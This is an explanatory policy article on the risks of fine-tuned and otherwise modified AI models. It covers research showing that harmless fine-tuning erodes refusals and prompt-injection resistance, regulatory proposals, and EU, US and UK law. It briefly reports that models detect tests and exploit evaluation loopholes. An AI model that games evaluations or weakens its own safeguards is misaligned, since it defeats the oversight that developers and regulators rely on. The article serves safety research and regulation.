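# Safeguards and restricted deployment for modified AI models: how downstream developers can reduce risk and how regulators can check it

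## Modified AI models and the two ways to show they are acceptable

A modified AI model is one that an organisation trained and someone else then changed, usually to make it better at a particular kind of work. The organisation that trained the original is the upstream developer, and anyone who modifies it is a downstream developer. Modification is common because it is cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading general-purpose model from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A small team can adapt an existing model for a tiny fraction of that. Some modifications make a model more dangerous, and researchers who study AI regulation have begun to ask what a downstream developer should have to show before deploying a modified model.

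*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from Cisco, the networking company. Its AI group turned Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a specialist for security analysts. The group trained it on 8 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of security text, then on about two million worked examples, and finally with rewards for correct answers. In one test, models had to match published software vulnerabilities to the type of flaw behind them. The Cisco model scored 75.3%, compared with 53.1% for Meta's own chat version of Llama and 72.8% for OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-5.

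The group also gave the model 400 harmful requests, covering malware, fraud, physical harm and other categories. On its own, the model refused or safely handled 54.25% of them, compared with 62.75% for Meta's chat version. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) before each request raised the figure to 93%, and a separate filter on inputs and outputs raised it to 98.25%. Cisco started from the base version of Llama, which comes before Meta's safety training, and the group says it did no dedicated safety work beyond basic instruction tuning, so the 8.5-point gap to Meta's version does not cleanly measure lost protection. The tests that showed capability gains cover an analyst's tasks and do not measure skill at attacking systems.

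ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) got a much worse result in *CyberLLMInstruct*. They fine-tuned seven downloadable models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses, then attacked each model in several standard ways. Resistance fell in every model and against every attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, dropped from 0.95 to 0.15. The fine-tuned models scored up to 92.5% on a test of security knowledge. But the training data deliberately included malware demonstrations and phishing material, so the experiment shows a bad case rather than what a careful firm should expect.

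### What a downstream developer changes

Llama is a foundation model, which means it is trained on broad data and people can adapt it to many tasks. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

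Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Upstream developers use it to make the model helpful in conversation. They also use it for refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down requests such as one for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Later training can disrupt what the model learned in refusal training, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

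Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, count scaffolding as a modification even though it does not change the model's weights. They define a downstream developer as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that another actor developed. They have good reason to define the term so broadly. Citing earlier work by Davidson and colleagues, they report that most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model raised its test performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

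The form of access determines how much a downstream developer can change a model and how much of the change others can see. A downstream developer may fine-tune a model through the upstream developer's service. It uploads training examples, the upstream developer runs the training on its own machines, and the downstream developer can then use the modified model without holding the weights. Stanford HAI (2024) concluded in a policy brief that offering fine-tuning this way brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

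A developer may instead download open weights and host the modified model itself. The upstream developer then can see little of the changes and has little control over them, although the downstream developer still decides who may use the result. Or the downstream developer may publish the modified weights, as Cisco did, which lets anyone run or further modify them. Access to the weights also has a safety advantage, because, as Williams and colleagues observe, a developer who holds them may be better able to find and correct a problem than one who has only uploaded data to a service.

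Many developers are involved. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

### How a modification raises risk

A modification can raise risk by adding capability or by weakening safeguards, which are the measures that stop a model's dangerous capabilities from being used. Williams and colleagues stress that either can happen unintentionally. For example, a firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software, so that the clients can repair them, has also made a model that can find flaws for an intruder. The firm can easily foresee that side effect, but it is harder to foresee that a model will become less likely to refuse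 harmful requests, because even harmless training data can cause this.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety. They tested two models before and after fine-tuning: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Meta's downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and their main measure was the share of answers with the worst grade.

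Qi and colleagues tested the harmless case with public datasets that developers commonly use to make models follow instructions better. After a single pass of training on one of these, Alpaca, the share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, raised the share from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Safety declined unevenly across categories, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. Qi and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with an imagined chatbot for high-school students, whose maker trusts the original model's safety training and does not notice that the customisation has damaged it.

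Both models are now old. In November 2026, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models from five families, using five harmless datasets, and measured how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points over the original model.

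How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. When seven of the models were trained with the lighter of two methods, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Two narrower datasets, of school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, in which the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, weakened refusals more than the lighter method, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

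Developers therefore need to test each fine-tuned model. The dataset gives a fair hint of the outcome but is not enough to predict it, and neither is a previous run. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, and the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

The result on narrow data offers specialist firms only limited reassurance. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the observation that models fine-tuned for a specialist domain often refuse substantially fewer harmful requests. The two findings are compatible if much domain training consists of general instructions and answers about the domain, which are more like Alpaca than a set of exam questions. Cisco's two million examples, for instance, mixed security questions with general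 chat, instruction following and some safety data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of degradation in models that take audio.

Researchers only partly understand why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Cao and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained probes on each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still distinguished the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. But at the last position before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median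 of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held.

The information that a request is harmful thus survives in the modified model, but it leads less reliably to a refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, on mathematical grounds, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the pathway that turns recognition into refusal. They hold that this explains both why the protection breaks easily and why developers can recover it. Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, they tested only English data, and they did not study fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far their numbers apply to the largest current models.

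### The proposal for a duty with two routes

Rules that bind only the upstream developer do little about a firm that undoes that developer's work. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford examine this gap with the European Union and the United Kingdom in mind. They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers, and that any regulation of upstream developers require them to take likely modifications into account. They present direct duties on downstream developers as one possible approach if the other measures are not enough.

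Under this approach, a downstream developer would have obligations only if the original model is already regulated, since the aim is to reinforce an existing regime and not to extend it to new models. A developer that modifies a regulated model would be in scope if it has intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards. As a backstop, the remaining developers would be in scope if they have other reasons to believe that the modification could have resulted in unacceptable risk. Regulators could specify what counts as a reason, and the article suggests an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a substantial amount of computing power used for the modification. EU law already sets different criteria.

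The evidence on harmless fine-tuning reveals a weakness in these questions. A firm that trains a model on ordinary instructions and never tests its refusals has not knowingly altered the safeguards, even if they are now much weaker. The backstop would cover the firm only if it had reason to suspect this change, and a firm that does not test will have fewer reasons to suspect it than one that does. A regulator could answer that results like those of Cao and colleagues are reason enough. However, general instruction data is so widely used that this reading would cover a very large number of developers, and Williams and colleagues want to keep the scope narrow.

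A developer in scope would have to register with the relevant authority and state which model it had modified, what it had changed and what it intended to do with the result. It would then have to show that the modified model is acceptable by one of two routes. On the low-risk route, it shows that the modification did not raise risk to an unacceptable level, for instance because the change makes no material difference to the original model's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting). On the mitigation route, it shows that it has effectively mitigated the risk "through additional safeguards or confining the model's use to a restricted environment".

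Williams and colleagues cover the mitigation route in that one sentence and those two examples, without saying which safeguards would count, how restricted the environment would have to be or what evidence a regulator should accept. They return to the idea briefly in their voluntary guidance, where they recommend that a developer that suspects it has increased risk carry out an assessment, and deploy only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

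Before the duties are imposed, they also advise monitoring the field, investigating harms that involve foundation models, and finding out whether modified versions were responsible. Verifiable cases are, in their words, "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm to a modification. If enough such harms occur despite guidance and upstream rules, the case for regulating downstream developers grows stronger. They say more research is needed before anyone can be confident that the approach is right.

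The thin record of harm is not the only reason for their caution. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and a regulator could have thousands of developers to monitor. Downstream developers may lack the access or knowledge to assess a model that someone else built. Williams and colleagues also worry that the quality of demanding safety work could decline as more organisations, including less experienced ones, have to do it. That last concern applies especially to the mitigation route, because a developer who takes it must design protections and show that they work, as well as measure what changed.

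### Why the low-risk route is not enough

If a regime offered only the low-risk route, a developer would have to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability or could not be misused to serious effect. The best-resourced companies in the field have been unable to show this. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies had not established that the models were dangerous either, and they chose to add safeguards rather than hold the models back. In effect, these upstream developers voluntarily took the mitigation route.

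Such proof is also becoming harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go undetected. Downstream developers face the same difficulty, often with less information about how the original model was built.

Some modified models are made specifically for their hazardous capability. Defenders value a model that is good at finding exploitable flaws, and a model that gives expert help with dangerous pathogens could serve both vaccine researchers and people with worse purposes. More thorough testing will not make such a model low-risk. If the law accepted only evidence that a model is low-risk, a regulator would have to keep this kind of model off the market or let it through without conditions. The mitigation route allows a hospital laboratory or a security team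 to use the model under controls that the general public would not accept or need.

In Cisco's safety tests, added measures raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused or handled safely from 54.25% to 98.25%, leaving 7 failures in 400, with no change to the weights. The requests came from a standard test set, and an attacker who can keep trying new wordings is harder to stop. How users access the model matters at least as much. A firm that hosts a model on its own machines can make the system prompt and the filter compulsory for every user. Cisco published the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without the extra layers of protection that its researchers strongly recommend.

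## Which downstream developers the law reaches

For most companies, fine-tuning someone else's model does not in itself create a legal duty. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have not enacted the two-route duty that Williams and colleagues describe. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI models and the products built on them. A downstream developer can fall under the act by using a very large amount of computing power to modify a general-purpose model, or by making or substantially changing a product that the act classes as high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, a developer can also break the law by marketing a system that readily produces certain sexual images and lacks adequate safeguards.

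### When a modified model gets a new provider

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. The act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the modified model's provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a "downstream modifier" becomes a provider only when its changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses.

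As an indicative test of significance, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Many modifiers will not know the original figure. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed one, which depends on the kind of model they started from:

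- If the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This class covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to it.
- For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Above 10^23, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as general-purpose.

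The European Commission notes in a footnote that control over a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the downstream actor made the modification. An upstream developer that keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model through its service could therefore remain responsible for the results, though the Commission leaves this to a case-by-case assessment.

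A company may also be covered if it uses its modified model only internally. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house use is out of scope.

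The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. They matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines appear to be unchanged since July 2025. In May 2026 the official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no change to the rule for modifiers.

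There is more pressure to change the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the figure would also raise the fallback threshold for modifiers, which is a third of it.

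### Why small fine-tuning runs fall outside the test

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token. Roughly two of the six go into running the token through the network, and four into working out how each weight should change. For a company that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, the calculation is:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

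If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out its training compute, the threshold is about 800,000 times the compute of the company's actual run. The company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. The actual run would take one chip about three hours, if the chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

When the modifier knows the original figure and retrains the whole network, the number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels out, so the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the upstream developer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion. Cisco used 8 billion in the first and largest text-training stage for its security model, around 600 times fewer than that threshold. The later stages would not bring the total to 5 trillion.

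Training runs much smaller than Cisco's can weaken a model's refusals. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a single pass over the Alpaca dataset did so. That dataset contains about 52,000 short examples, so 10 million tokens is a realistic size for such a run. Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but a poor one for whether it still declines harmful requests. Williams and colleagues suggest a scoping rule based on whether a developer knowingly changed the safeguards, which would at least cover a firm that removed them on purpose with a small run.

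EU law arguably already covers such a firm. The compute figure is only indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Stripping the refusals from one of the most advanced models may change that risk a great deal, even though it takes trivial compute. But this reading is hard to rely on, because the European Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will not bring obligations. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a firm that had followed this advice.

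The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". It reasons in part that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should be responsible for it. This implies that the original provider can be expected to anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. That expectation is fair for the general tendency, since the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals is well documented. It is less fair for an individual model, since even repeated runs on the same data can give different results, as Cao and colleagues found.

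### What a modifier above the threshold must do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document the modification, but not the whole model, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt the modifier from these duties.

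The modifier can contest the EU's systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for removing the classification. In the Commission's view, a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The safeguards do count towards meeting that duty.

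### Modifying a high-risk system

A separate part of the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, regardless of compute. An AI system is a working product, usually with a model inside it. The act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain listed purposes in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

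Under Article 25(1), a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of these circumstances:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

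A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. A firm that adapts a general office assistant to rank job applicants would ordinarily become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the assistant's instructions and not its weights.

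Marketing can have the same effect. Draft guidelines from May 2026, summarised by Mayer Brown, treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A downstream developer that wants to stay outside this part of the act therefore has to state in its sales material, as well as its technical documents, that its product is not for high-risk uses.

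These rules have little to do with the hazards that motivate the mitigation route. Whether a model is high-risk depends on its intended use, not on how good it is at finding exploitable software flaws or advising on dangerous pathogens. A research assistant for virologists may not be on the list.

The rules are also not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to postpone the high-risk obligations, including those in Article 25, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list of sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The obligations for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

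Systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly remain exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company that buys such a system and modifies it in 2028 may therefore bring it under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Omnibus left the circumstances in Article 25(1) unchanged but specified what help a new provider can expect. Under the amended article, the initial provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. This partly addresses the concern that downstream developers cannot properly assess something another company built. But an initial provider can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk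 one.

### The image ban as a legal counterpart of the mitigation route

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both took effect on 2 December 2026 (Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

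Many general image generators could produce such material if nothing stopped them, and the EU did not ban them all. Under the Omnibus, a provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. For other systems, the ban applies only if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
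- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Whether a capable system is lawful therefore depends on its safety measures. A developer can lawfully market a system that has the dangerous capability by controlling how people can use it, which is the central idea of the mitigation route. The Omnibus states in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

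The recitals also describe acceptable measures in more detail than Williams and colleagues do. They mention cleaning the training data, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way for people to report material for the provider to act on. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on a website, may also have to follow up cases of misuse.

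No compute threshold applies, so a small firm that fine-tunes an image model and sells the result as an app has to meet the same standard as the largest developers. Unlike the proposed duty, the law does not require the firm to register or prove anything to a regulator beforehand, but the firm needs evidence when an authority asks whether its safeguards were adequate. Testing safeguards against child abuse material may itself produce illegal images. The recitals treat legitimate compliance testing as permissible where national law provides a defence, so a developer would need to check the law of the country in which it tests.

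The obligations of anyone who publishes weights depend heavily on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the binding text does not define. Suppose an upstream developer releases an image model with sound protections, and someone else removes them with a few hours of fine-tuning. If that modification is significant, the upstream developer has met its obligation and the person who markets the stripped version has broken the law. If it is not, the upstream developer would need protections that survive fine-tuning, which is a far more demanding standard. The recitals say only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and give open-source releases as an example. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the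 ban until 8 January 2027. Those guidelines could settle the question.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it.

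On the most natural reading, a company that adds 4.2 × 10^18 operations to another firm's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use the 10^26 operations that trained the original. The wording leaves some doubt, since the definition of a frontier model does not specify who must have done the original training. But the opposite reading would make every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large enough open model a frontier developer, and the requirement about the person's own compute would have little effect. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model.

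New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and it too is aimed at large developers of frontier models. The version the legislature first passed would also have covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the original was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

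California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was the most explicit American attempt to divide responsibility for fine-tuned models. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and the company that did the fine-tuning would have had a developer's duties. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the upstream developer would have had to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Critics objected that developers who publish weights cannot control what others do with them. The 70-billion-parameter example would have reached only about one seven-millionth of the operations threshold.

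No federal statute places comparable duties on developers who modify models. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting for training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court or Congress displaces it. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. Unlike the EU ban, it does not make an image generator's legality depend on its safeguards.

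The United Kingdom has no general AI statute with a threshold for modified models. Regulators apply existing law, so a modified model in a medical device or one that processes personal data is subject to the same medical-device and data protection rules as any other model. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The government has taken a stricter approach in criminal law. Its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, which would cover someone who fine-tunes a model for that purpose at home.

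### Modifiers who will ignore any rule

One objection to duties on downstream developers is that the most dangerous ones will not comply. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime will not register it, and can download open weights and fine-tune them anonymously. Fine-tuning takes little computing, about three chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter example, so it leaves little for a regulator to find. Honest firms would then pay to comply with rules that do nothing about the most dangerous developers.

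Supporters of such a duty can reply that it is meant for identifiable firms, which have customers, assets and a reputation to lose. Many of these firms will have weakened a model's safeguards by accident, like the maker of the school chatbot that Qi and colleagues imagine. They would repair the damage if the law required them to look for it. A duty also stops a firm from gaining a competitive advantage by removing protections that an upstream developer had to build.

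This reply is convincing about careless firms. It is also partly convincing about malicious users, because they often depend on what legitimate firms provide. A criminal with little skill may be unable to train a general model to find software flaws expertly, but can misuse one that a security company has already trained and offers to the public. If the company has to control access before it deploys the model, the criminal loses an easy source of help. The EU image ban applies both to people who deliberately use a system to make prohibited material and to providers who leave a system unguarded.

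The objection still holds for a capable person who needs only the original open weights. No duty on downstream firms will stop that person, so what matters is the upstream developer's decisions about what the model can do and whether to publish its weights. A downstream duty can therefore only supplement the upstream rules, as Williams and colleagues also present it. How much it adds depends on how much harm comes through identifiable firms, which is hard to estimate because there are few verified cases. Lowering the EU's compute threshold to cover ordinary fine-tuning would be a poor response to this uncertainty, because it would burden thousands of harmless projects and still miss people who modify models anonymously.

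## Measuring what a modification changed and choosing a route

A downstream developer has to test whether a modification has made a model more dangerous, because it cannot tell from its training data alone. Williams and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require tests for new dangerous capabilities, so that developers know where to add mitigations. There is no settled procedure for ordinary fine-tuned models, but the outline is fairly clear. The developer states which harms it fears, tests the original and modified models side by side, and uses the results to choose between the low-risk route and the mitigation route.

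The most detailed official guidance is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. The part on dangerous capabilities is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and the drafting group's chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Most downstream developers will never have to follow it, but its methods also suit smaller projects.

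### Testing the original and the modified model

A developer needs to describe the feared harm precisely enough to test for it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe each harm by who would cause it, how, and against what target. One example is someone without technical expertise using a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. They advise starting with the scenarios that demand the least skill from the model, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

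The developer then picks tests that serve as proxies for the harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists several public ones. Cybench and CVE-Bench measure skill at attacking systems, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures practical laboratory knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for judging how dangerous either is.

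Capability and refusals need separate measurements. On a hazard benchmark, a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. If the original model refuses a fifth of the questions and fine-tuning removes those refusals, the score will rise even though the model has learned nothing new. Under the Code, evaluators therefore get the version with the fewest safety measures and look for refusals that artificially lower the score. A downstream developer that holds the weights can remove the refusals from both the original and the modified model and compare their scores, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot. Refusals need to be tested on the version that users will get, with the same system prompt and filters. If the modification consists of new tools, the developer has to test the model with those tools attached.

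Small differences in set-up can distort the comparison. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) showed that safety results change substantially with details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The developer should run both models several times under identical settings. It also has to test the exact version that it will deploy, not one from another training run on the same data.

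Even a careful comparison can mislead if nobody reads the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers that an automated judge marked as unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for one model and from 7% to 36% for another. The training had taught the models to reply with a single letter, and they often answered the unsafe prompts that way too. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information.

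The choice of test could even reverse the conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, it became safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Two automated judges also gave conflicting results, because one measured compliance and the other measured harmful content, and a model can answer an unsafe question harmlessly. A developer should therefore choose its prompts and judges before seeing any results, and use more than one of each. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are.

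### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Appendix 2 of the Code contains the nearest official equivalent of the low-risk route. It lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model" instead of assessing it entirely from scratch. For a modified model, the natural reference is the original. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and three conditions have to hold:

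- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general and hazardous capability, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

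A model can meet these conditions for one risk and fail them for another. Specialist security training will often raise scores on tests of cyberattack skill while leaving knowledge of pathogens unchanged. New tools can make a model fail the first condition even if its weights stay the same, for example when a model that could only describe an attack can now run code against a live network. Weakened refusals fall under the third condition. Although that condition covers only known differences, a provider that skips the refusal tests would still have to explain why it ignored the published evidence that fine-tuning erodes refusals.

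The reference model must also qualify, either because it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or because it passed the Code's full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The first option is generous because it accepts older models without any assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The second seems to stop developers from using each slightly more capable version as the reference for the next, because a model that took the shortcut has not completed the full assessment.

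The provider also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safety measures. The Code presumes that a provider has this for its own models. For another provider's model, it presumes this only if the provider making the modification has all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the weights.

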